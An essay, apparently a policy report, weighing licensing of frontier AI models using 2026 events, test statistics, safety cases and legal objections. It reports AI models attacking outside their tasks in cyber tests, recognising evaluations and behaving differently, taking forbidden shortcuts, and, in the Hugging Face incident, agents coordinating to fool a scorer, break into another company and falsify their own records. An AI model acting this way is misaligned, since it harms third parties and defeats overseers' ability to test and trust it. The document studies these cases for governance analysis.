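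The administration says none of this was licensing, because the executive order disclaims it, the testing was voluntary, and the companies chose their own release dates. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented the September accord as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them. The Congressional Research Service likewise described the order as "stopping short of formal licensing". OpenAI distinguished itself from Anthropic by calling its own preview voluntary.

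This reading of the executive order is correct, but it doesn't cover the export controls, which didn't come from the order. Just Security's argument about the order, that the courts would stop an unlawful permit scheme, is less reassuring when officials can use a different law. The controls ended after 18 days in a settlement, which left open whether export law allows the government to take a model away from everyone.

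### Could a developer have refused?

Anthropic could not have refused the order on 12 June, because violating export controls can be a crime. The company kept obeying it despite thinking it was mistaken. For those 18 days, Anthropic needed the government's permission to offer its models to foreigners, and in practice to anyone.

But Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. This weakens one part of Conner's argument, the claim that the administration was punishing companies for not complying with its requests. There is no public record of Anthropic turning down a request about Fable. Conner also points to the company's legal fight with the Defense Department, which began in February, but nobody has shown that it led to the export controls. The case does show that taking part in voluntary testing gave a developer no protection. Government testers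 had seen the safeguards, and the government still took the model offline three days after launch because of somebody else's report.

OpenAI's case is harder because no law required it to agree, and nobody has published evidence of a threat. Suppose a health inspector closes a restaurant and, less than two weeks later, asks the owner of the restaurant next door to delay opening. The second owner is legally free to refuse, but most owners would wait, even if the inspector never mentioned the first restaurant.

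OpenAI may also have wanted to keep good relations with a large customer, or been concerned about misuse. But it described a limited preview as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", even though it had been ready to make the models broadly available that same day. This explanation makes little sense unless OpenAI thought that ignoring the request would put the public launch at risk.

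In June and early July, Anthropic literally needed a licence, and OpenAI behaved as if it needed one. On the four questions used to compare other regimes, American practice came close to full licensing. The state could stop a release, a model stayed off the market while officials were undecided, and the developer had to satisfy them. But applicants had none of the protections that a well-drafted law provides: a written standard, a deadline and an appeal.

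The word "licensing" fits the months since then less well. A developer can miss the SI Force's deadlines without any stated penalty, and the accord doesn't restrict the release of models. The August framework is formally voluntary, but the companies briefed on it agreed to take part, so their behaviour can't show what would happen to one that declined. A developer would test this by releasing a covered model without offering the government its 30 days. The administration's account of the review as voluntary would be much more credible if Commerce then did nothing, but few people would still accept it if Commerce sent another letter.

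A written standard might have prevented the dispute over Fable. On 12 June neither the industry nor the government had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, so Anthropic had no scale to point to and officials had none to check their decision against. By the time the controls ended, Anthropic had started drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score jailbreaks on how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack and how easily others could find them. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right.

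## Can tests show that a model is safe enough to license?

Testers found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, but the government took the model offline three days after its launch because of a narrower way around its safeguards. An authority deciding whether to license the model would have had to judge how strong the testers' result was as evidence of safety.

A test can support the claim that a model is dangerous, or that testers looked for danger and found none. A licence requires the further claim that the model is safe enough to release on the terms the developer proposes. Finding no danger is useful evidence for that claim but doesn't establish it, just as a building inspector who finds no rot in the beams within reach can't promise that the roof will hold in a storm.

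One clear case is enough to establish a danger. UK AISI observed several during the hacking exercise that led to Mythos 5's attempted supply-chain attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside its task that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

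Even so, finding a danger in a test doesn't settle whether to refuse a licence. UK AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access and run it without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. OpenAI (2026) points out that tests with lowered safeguards don't show how the public version ordinarily behaves.

The AI Security Institute placed models in 297 scenarios as research agents inside an AI company, and none spontaneously sabotaged the research. The institute advised caution, partly because the scenarios covered a limited range of misbehaviour. The small number of scenarios is another reason for caution.

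### How much a clean test rules out

Let p be the probability that a model fails in any one trial. The probability that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, statisticians commonly set this probability at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%.

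For 297 clean scenarios, counted as one trial each, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. For 10,000 clean trials, it is 0.03%. At 100 million uses a day, a 0.03% failure rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. Testers would need 300 million clean trials to lower the bound to one failure a day.

How much this matters depends on the failure. A developer could tolerate 30,000 rude replies a day, but a single usable plan for a biological weapon might be too many. The worst failures may also be so rare that a small test misses them. A model that went outside its task once in 1,000 runs would have about a 96% chance of completing 43 runs without doing so.

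The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and represent real use. Scenarios written by one team tend to resemble each other. If the 297 scenarios covered only 30 distinct situations, the upper bound would be about 10% instead of 1%.

Representative trials are even harder to arrange. After several incidents in 2026, Anthropic searched its records for signs that models had reached the internet during tests, and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the first scan flagged. The review found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, in which a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet. The tiny failure rate obtained by dividing four by several million would not describe ordinary use or what happens when somebody misconfigures a test.

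### From a test result to a decision

No test can reduce the chance of danger to zero, so an authority has to decide how much danger to accept. In a simplified example, a new model has a 1% chance of being seriously dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 1,000 units, and releasing any model brings a benefit of 5 units. Without a test, the expected loss is 1% of 1,000, or 10 units, which is more than the benefit, so the authority should refuse the license.

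Suppose the authority now uses a strong test, which catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are safe. The test passes 10 of the dangerous models and 7,920 of the safe ones. A model that passes therefore has a 10 in 7,930 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.13%. The expected loss falls to 1.3, so a pass justifies release.

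A weak test catches only 30% of dangerous models and still flags 20% of safe ones, so it barely distinguishes them. It passes 70 dangerous models along with the same 7,920 safe ones. A model that passes has about a 0.88% chance of being dangerous and an expected loss of 8.8, so the authority should refuse even a model that passed. With these numbers, a pass justifies release only if the test catches at least about 60% of dangerous models.

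The answer also depends on how worried the authority was before the test. The table gives the expected loss from releasing a model, which the authority compares with the benefit of 5.

| Chance of serious danger before testing | No test | After passing the strong test | After passing the weak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 10 | 1.3 | 8.8 |
| 10% | 100 | 13.7 | 88.6 |

If the chance beforehand was 0.1%, the authority could release the model untested, and if it was 10%, even a pass on the strong test wouldn't justify approval. A pass turns a refusal into an approval only if that chance was between 0.5% and about 4%. Two officials who agree on every detail of a test can therefore still disagree about the licence, because they started with different estimates. A licensing authority has to resolve that disagreement, while a testing body can simply publish its result.

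Refusals will often look wrong in hindsight. If a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous before testing, about 22 of every 23 models that fail the strong test are safe. The developers of those 22 would have a fair complaint, but refusing all 23 is still correct because the dangerous one would do so much damage.

A real authority wouldn't know any of these numbers well. Carpenter and Ezell doubted that regulators could put usable probabilities on AI's harms at all. The share of dangerous models that a test catches is also hard to measure, because testers have few models they already know are seriously dangerous. The recent evidence does show several ways a strong test can become weak.

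### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

A tester under-elicits a model when the test fails to bring out something the model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a model's abilities depend on how long it is given to think and on scaffolding, the software and tools that developers build around it. The trade association techUK, summarising UK AISI's report of December 2025, noted that scaffolding was still a key source of progress. Testers have a few weeks and a limited budget, while the model may have millions of users, who can keep improving their tools for years.

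The institute's forecasts show how easily experts can underestimate this. Its estimate of the doubling time for models' cyber abilities fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. A pass mark based on the November estimate would have been out of date within three months. An American licensing authority might struggle to update it that quickly, because federal agencies must consult the public and give reasons before they change binding rules, as Khan notes.

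The cheating that UK AISI found in its cyber tests can cause the opposite mistake. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut may score higher than it could by hacking alone, and an authority that looked only at scores might then refuse the licence because it overestimated the model's hacking ability.

UK AISI's experts got past the safeguards of every system in its inaugural report, though the UK government said the time this took rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. A licence that required unbreakable safeguards would have kept all those models off the market, so a law would have to specify how many hours of expert effort safeguards must withstand, and for which dangers.

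### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, can make tests unrepresentative, and running more of them doesn't help. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Chinese models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is evaluating them.

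The 96% figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently. A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that always considers this may do so in ordinary use too. A model's written reasoning also doesn't reveal everything. In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model's awareness of evaluation was "not always verbalized".

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic therefore also looked at the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, it found signs that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection seems right, because the authority in the decision example would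 need that information to tell a strong test from a weak one.

Other experiments have measured the effect on behaviour, with mixed results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation shifted its performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was false.

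A small test of Fable 5.2 seems to contradict Hsu and Arnesen's results. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the tester added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice (2026) calls these results very tentative in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The two sets of results may still be compatible, because the added sentence also told the model what the benchmark was measuring.

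These experiments suggest that awareness can bias a result in either direction. An authority that saw only the 7% would think Fable 5.2 about five times more honest than it was without the hint. If the authority relied on tests like Hsu and Arnesen's, it might refuse to license a model that behaves better in practice.

Test awareness also makes it hard to tell whether safety training has worked. In a 2025 study, OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research trained models not to take covert actions, and the rate of these actions fell from about 13% to 0.4%. But The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the models often recognised the tests, and that the researchers showed this recognition itself reduced the rate. In October 2026, UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that some newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in versions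 of the hacking exercise, but disagreed about whether training or suspicion of a test was the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Testers can respond by making their tests more realistic. The AI Security Institute built a tool that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models considered that they might be in a test much less often there than in Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing tool. Testers can also measure whether models can tell an evaluation from real use, as Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* when they checked whether models would sabotage research. An authority could require this measurement with every application. If a model can easily tell the two apart, its good behaviour in the test should count for less.

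### Models that change after the test

A test result applies only to the version tested. When UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model did not solve Cooling Tower, one of the institute's two simulated attacks. A month later, the institute tested a newer version, which solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and the other simulation in six of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Unless the law required another test for each new version, a licence based on the April result would also have covered the newer one, despite its dangerous new ability.

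New evidence can undermine a finding even if the model stays the same. In its assessment of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after the incidents in cyber evaluations. An authority that had licensed models based on the "very low" rating would have had to review those licences.

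### Secret tests and monitoring in use

Classified testing would fix some of these problems, since it keeps the questions from developers and lets weapons specialists judge the answers. The UK government says its National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies already work closely with UK AISI. Khan writes that the United States has the expertise but lacks usable clearances and data-sharing arrangements for applying it to models. Keeping the questions secret does little about evaluation awareness, since a model can recognise a test without having seen its questions before. Outsiders also can't check a classified result, which makes it a weak basis for refusing a licence if the company appeals.

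Monitoring a model after release has a large statistical advantage, because the trials are real uses. If a licence at first allows only 1% of the expected 100 million uses a day, people will use the model 30 million times in 30 days. If nobody finds a failure in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of one in 10 million, or ten failures a day at full scale. The upper bound from the test with 10,000 trials was 30,000 failures a day.

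That calculation assumes that early users resemble later ones and that someone would notice a failure. Attackers may wait for the full release, and a person who gets help with a weapon won't report it. Monitoring also doesn't work for open-weight models, and it may become less reliable even for models that run as a service. UK AISI interviewed 25 experts for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a study of how auditing before release, monitoring in use and investigation after incidents could all get harder. AISI's later tests indicate that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening.

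*Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends stronger safeguards after release, standard access for outside testers, and model reasoning that people can read. These measures would help most with harms that build up gradually. If the first failure could be a catastrophe, an authority would still have to decide before release, using the evidence it had.

### Making the developer argue its case

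In some dangerous industries, a company has to submit a safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe enough for a particular use. The company states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For example, an AI developer might claim that a model offered as a service won't give a beginner serious help with a biological weapon. The developer could support this by claiming that a filter blocks dangerous requests, that staff catch users who keep trying, and that nobody can steal the weights. A biology test that found no dangerous ability would then be one piece of evidence, and the authority could see what it left unproved.

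As with any licence, a gap in the evidence counts against the developer. OpenAI's blueprint proposes a milder duty, under which developers would explain why the remaining risks are appropriately managed but could redact what they publish. Khan recommends that developers file an unredacted copy with a regulator, which could check whether anything important was missing.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) has some features of a safety case. It sets out several specific pathways by which misalignment in Mythos Preview could lead to harm. Three days after publishing it in April, Anthropic clarified that its experts had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. A test score alone would not have shown how much of the system the experts attacked, but reviewers can check that claim in a written argument.

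Checking a developer's safety claims may require people inside the company. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work at the developer and test these claims one at a time. The claims about monitoring include that monitors cover every internal use of a model, would detect a model running out of control, and are themselves trustworthy. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

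A safety case can still have flaws that are hard to see. If a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests and human review misses 1% of what gets through, the two together miss one in 10,000, but only if they fail independently. A request disguised well enough to fool the filter may also fool the reviewers, and then the review adds little. The authority would need staff who can find that flaw. A safety case also can't cover a danger that nobody has thought of.

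Putting the burden on the developer also makes delays in testing more disruptive. After the incident with Mythos 5, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring. It resumed most evaluations around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Because AISI's tests are voluntary, the pause didn't stop any developer from releasing a model. If a licence had depended on those tests, every applicant would have had to wait, including developers whose models weren't involved in the incident.

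### Judging developers instead of models

If findings about a model go out of date so quickly, an authority might do better to judge the company instead of the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for this approach, which they call entity-based regulation. They don't propose a licence, but their argument is relevant to what a licence should cover. In their example, the rules would apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and development, whatever models it trains.

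Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and medicines. A tablet doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail, so regulators supervise the bank. They think frontier AI is more like banking, and that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se". Two models that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, and a company can lose a powerful algorithm to a spy without releasing any model.

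They also point out that if rules apply only once a model shows dangerous properties, a developer has a reason not to look for them. A licence that depends on test results creates a similar incentive, since a developer that tests half-heartedly has fewer problems to report. An authority that judged the company could count weak testing as a failing.

A company's practices are also easier to check than the absence of danger. An auditor can find out whether the company logs internal use, investigates incidents and retests a model after changing it. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI can be set so that auditors can verify them. These checks don't depend on how a model behaves when it picks up signs that it is being tested.

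But good practices are only indirect evidence that a model is safe. Bank supervisors have long records of which control failures lead to losses, while nobody yet knows which AI practices prevent catastrophes.

A careful company can still train an unexpectedly capable model, so an authority could judge both the company and its models. It would license the company based on its practices and let it release routine updates without further approval. If a model's tests showed a large increase in a dangerous ability, the company would have to submit a safety case before releasing the model. The tests would only have to detect the increase, which is easier than proving that a model is safe. However, a model that hid its abilities could still be released as a routine update.

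## The argument for licensing and the objections to it

However weak the tests are, somebody has to decide whether to release each model, and usually that is the developer. People who favour licensing want a public authority to decide instead. Their reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Releasing some models could cause severe harm that nobody can undo.
2. Developers would bear only part of that harm, and they compete on speed.
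3. Lawsuits and disclosure work mostly after the event.
4. A developer may ignore a tester who has no authority.
5. Therefore someone accountable to the public must be able to withhold permission.

### What supporters ask for

Many people who accept the premises of the argument for licensing want something weaker than licensing. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer*). But the company's June 2026 plan left every release decision to the developer.

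In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the company had previously supported only transparency rules because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and an early law might have missed the worst of them. Now, he wrote, "the risks are clearly here". He compares frontier models to aeroplanes and proposes that their release be "blocked or reversed" if they don't meet high safety standards.

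The comparison with aeroplanes suggests a stricter rule than the one Amodei proposes. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design and then separately approves its manufacture. An airliner can't carry passengers without this approval. Amodei is asking for a power to block models, so Anthropic's framework would let a developer launch a model that nobody had approved.

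In September 2026, 20 advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, urged Senate leaders to let the government set binding safety standards. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and more examination of models before developers release them or use them internally. They argued that AI companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust and couldn't be left to write their own rules. But they didn't ask for licensing, and Congress could enforce binding standards with a licence, a blocking power or fines alone.

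Mark and Scher come closest to the full conclusion. They write that developers should release frontier models only when the government can assure the public that the models are safe.

### How well the premises hold up

The premise about severe harm is plausible, but nobody knows how likely such harm is. Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons to expect trouble: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards are hard to make reliable, and models can spread quickly. Some of the damage would be permanent, because a company can switch off a service but can't take back published weights or a weapon design that a user has already copied. Amodei expects severe biological risks to be harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers in biology have a strong advantage over defenders.

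Guha and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, question whether models are the right target for regulation. People can already find relevant information about biological weapons with a search engine or in a library, so regulators might achieve more by controlling the materials. This objection has weakened since then, because in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help a novice make such a weapon. Governments can also regulate both models and materials, and Anthropic's proposals include screening orders for synthetic genes. But Guha and colleagues are right that the argument for licensing requires a model to add to the danger, which is harder to show than that the model can provide dangerous facts.

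An invented example shows how a developer's interests can differ from the public's. A company would earn an extra $2 billion, and its customers would gain $3 billion, if it launched a model now instead of testing it for three more months. But launching now carries a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, which the extra testing would prevent.

The expected harm is $10 billion, twice the total benefit of $5 billion, so society would be better off waiting. But if the company is worth $500 billion, that is the most it can lose. Its expected loss is only $0.5 billion, and it can expect a net gain of $1.5 billion from launching.

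Now suppose the danger is a one in ten chance of $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is still $10 billion, but this time the company could pay for all the damage. If it expects the courts to make it pay, it will wait. Liability can therefore make a company careful in advance, as long as the damage is no larger than the company's assets. The premise about lawsuits holds for catastrophes beyond that size, and for harms that a court couldn't trace to a particular model.

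Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos suggests that developers have motives besides money. But a company that delays a release alone may lose customers to its competitors. A licensing requirement would at least make every developer in the same country wait.

Disclosure can give people a warning in time, as it would under OpenAI's plan, but it doesn't stop a company from releasing a model. Companies may also fail to disclose what the law requires. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55% of a sample of American clinical trials broke federal reporting rules. Sponsors risked penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided punishing them. A licensing requirement gives a company a stronger reason to hand over its data, because the company can't sell its product until it does.

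Little public evidence shows whether developers ignore testers, because testers mostly report to developers in private. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 is ambiguous evidence, because it followed the order against Anthropic. Senate negotiators seem unwilling to rely on lawsuits or goodwill. Stan reports that their draft combines a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions) with the power to block unsafe models.

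Even if all four premises are true, they only justify a power to stop dangerous releases. A licensing requirement also stops releases that officials are still undecided about. To justify that, supporters must also show that wrongly delaying a model usually does less harm than wrongly releasing one.

In the example of the $10 trillion catastrophe, the three-month wait is the better choice whenever the chance of catastrophe is above one in 2,000. No official could prove that a catastrophe with so low a probability was imminent, so a blocking power that required such proof would be useless. But if the true chance were one in 10,000, the wait would cost society $4 billion more than it saved. The case for a licence over a blocking power depends on probabilities this small, and current tests can't measure them.

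### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of capture-the-flag tasks that each involve a known software flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them set up a message board in a shared software store, where other agents found it.

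About 1,200 agents used the board, and by 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work of fooling the automated scorer. This work led them to attack Hugging Face on 11 July, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part, although they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated.

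The incident supports several of the premises. Some of the harm from OpenAI's test fell on another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had not intended the agents to communicate, let alone organise an attack. The break-in was far less serious than the catastrophes licensing is meant to prevent, but it shows that a leading developer can lose control of its agents for days.

The investigation also shows what outsiders can learn without legal powers. OpenAI invited METR back twice and gave it more than 1,000 unredacted records. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR stated that it had removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

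But METR also disclosed that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its findings. An authority with the power to demand records wouldn't need to worry about being invited back. METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such behaviour, including searches of training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

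The incident is much weaker evidence for a release licence. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. Sol had just been through the closest thing the United States had to a licensing process, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, two days before the attack. The harm came from OpenAI's internal use of both models, which a release licence doesn't cover.

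A licence for internal use might not have helped either, because it would probably exempt testing, and these agents were taking a test. The authority would have to regulate how developers test their models, much as a permit to handle dangerous pathogens sets rules for the laboratory. For example, the authority could require that agents under test have no route to the internet and that a person can stop all of them at once.

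The Sanders and Casar bill could reach that far, because it would require a permit to develop advanced AI. Wilkins reports that AI companies would have to give a new department complete access to their computer systems and buildings, and that the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. An emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act also covers internal use, but the Secretary of Commerce would have had about three days to use it between the first message on the board and the attack. Somebody would first have had to notice the board, understand it and tell the Secretary.

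### Incumbents and concentrated power

Critics have long argued that licensing would protect the companies that already lead. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) wrote that under licensing, only a handful of companies could build the best models. Thousands of products would depend on the same few models, so one security flaw could expose them all. Those companies would also decide what chatbots may discuss and have even more influence over policy.

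Guha and colleagues point to medicine, where one study put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion. Another found that makers of novel medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established companies. Guha and colleagues see more promise in incident reports and outside audits. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* recommends both as ways for a government to check companies' claims without greatly expanding its own staff.

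It isn't clear that the leading developers want a licence for this reason. When Amodei's essay appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. But OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023 and left it out of its plan three years later, which would be odd if licensing were a good way to exclude rivals. In any case, a company can benefit from a rule that is also good for the public.

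Supporters reply that high thresholds would spare small companies. If applying for a licence cost $20 million, it would add 4% to the cost of a $500 million model but triple the cost of a $10 million one. A threshold that exempts the cheaper model removes most of this unfairness, and the financial limits in Anthropic's framework are meant to do this.

High thresholds don't help a company that is just big enough to challenge the leaders. It would have to apply for its first license while competing with companies that had already applied for several, and it might have only one model to sell while it waited. If the rules also depended on revenue, a company just below the limit would have a reason to stay there.

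A deeper objection to thresholds, from Kapoor and Narayanan, is that the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper. At that rate, a model that costs $500 million to train today would cost about $11 million in seven years. The authority would have to lower its thresholds until they covered many small developers, or keep them unchanged and let dangerous models go unlicensed. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that a compute threshold would work for a few years at most.

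Supporters can accept that conclusion and still want the licence, because a delay of a few years would be enough to repair a lot of software and stockpile protective equipment. But the delay could be much shorter, since Chinese open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models by only four to seven months on cyber tasks.

A blocking power does less to protect incumbents than licensing does, because companies don't have to apply for anything. Small companies would still be more vulnerable to it, since a 45-day order that a larger company could easily survive may put a company with one product out of business.

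Informal arrangements can favour large companies too. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish its framework for reviewing models. Officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the August briefings, so those developers can't prepare for the review. A published licensing law would let them prepare, even if applying was expensive.

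### Political abuse and free speech

An official who can stop a release can also demand something in return for allowing it. The Center for American Progress describes several ways a president could abuse the current American arrangements. Officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. They could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. Or they could secretly require a company to keep its model from expressing certain opinions. These cases are hypothetical, but the secrecy of the process would make such abuses hard to detect.

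Londoño (2026) makes a similar argument in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Londoño expects industry and politicians to influence any agency that approves models, and considers retaliation especially likely because AI models produce speech. The concern about speech is realistic, since Chinese regulators already test whether models' answers fit official values.

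Even so, Londoño thinks the informal American system might be worse than a formal licence. An agency like the FDA must decide on technical grounds and give public reasons that companies can challenge. In June, Anthropic instead had to negotiate privately over an order whose standards nobody had published. In October, Londoño argued in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies still had few clear limits.

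The usual reply is to limit that power by law, with published criteria, deadlines and access to the courts. In his essay, Amodei proposes restricting it to four specific risks and adding protection against favouritism. The Center for American Progress would also let Congress overturn a restriction.

These limits would reduce the problem but not remove it. A judge may hesitate to overrule officials who cite national security, particularly if the evidence is classified. The criteria also have to be specific. According to Wilkins, the Sanders and Casar bill would let the head of the new department define "advanced" AI and change the definition as the technology developed. This would keep the law up to date, but it would also let that official decide which companies need permission.

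The US Constitution may require some limits on licensing. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that what a language model writes is protected speech, because otherwise the government could dictate what models can and must write. The courts haven't settled the question. Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects text people create with a model, but not the model's weights.

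If courts did treat releasing a model as speech, a licence would be a prior restraint, meaning that it would restrict speech in advance. Mark and Scher explain that courts allow some licences of this kind, but only with four safeguards:

- The law sets clear standards for approval.
- Officials decide promptly.
- Applicants can go to court.
- The government has to justify a refusal.

A licence might not need these safeguards if it were neutral about content, like a rule on how late a concert may run. Mark and Scher think AI tests might count as neutral if they targeted dangerous conduct instead of opinions. But the tests usually examine text, so a court might decide that they regulate content, and the government would then have to meet a much stricter standard. Mark and Scher still think courts would probably uphold a careful licensing law.

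The four safeguards would make an American licence much more like a blocking power. Officials couldn't leave an application undecided for months, and the developer would no longer have to prove that its model was safe enough. The main remaining difference is that every developer would have to apply, so officials would see each model before its release instead of relying on somebody to warn them about it.

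The objection about political abuse applies at least as strongly to a blocking power, because officials choose which companies to use it against. In July 2026 Representative Ted Lieu sponsored a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Companies would not need permission to release a model under such a law, but an official could still declare an emergency because of which company made the model.

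Licensing creates an additional opportunity for abuse, since officials can hurt a company by not answering its application. A deadline after which the developer may release the model would prevent this, but it would also let through any model that officials hadn't finished reviewing.

### The cost of delay

When officials delay a safe model, everyone who would have used it loses its benefits, which can include greater safety. Anthropic notes that a model that can find flaws in software can also help defenders repair them, and that abilities useful for making a virus more dangerous can also speed up drug discovery. Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 that automated searches for software flaws might eventually help defenders more than attackers, if defenders could find and fix the flaws first.

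The length of the delay matters a great deal. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA's median review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for a standard drug was 10.1 months, though researchers thought the agency might have saved time by accepting weaker evidence. If a ten-month review had delayed an American model with new hacking abilities, attackers might have been able to download a comparable Chinese model before the review ended. Defenders waiting for the American model would then have been worse off than without the review. But the delay might also have slowed the Chinese developers if they had been learning from the American model's outputs.

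In his essay, Amodei compares AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs to argue for regulation, but he also complains that drugs typically spend seven or eight years in the regulatory process and wants faster approval for those that AI helps to discover. He justifies the difference by saying that AI brings new dangers quickly, while drug regulators built their system for a slower pace of discovery. The distinction is reasonable, but an AI regulator could also end up with rules made for a slower technology.

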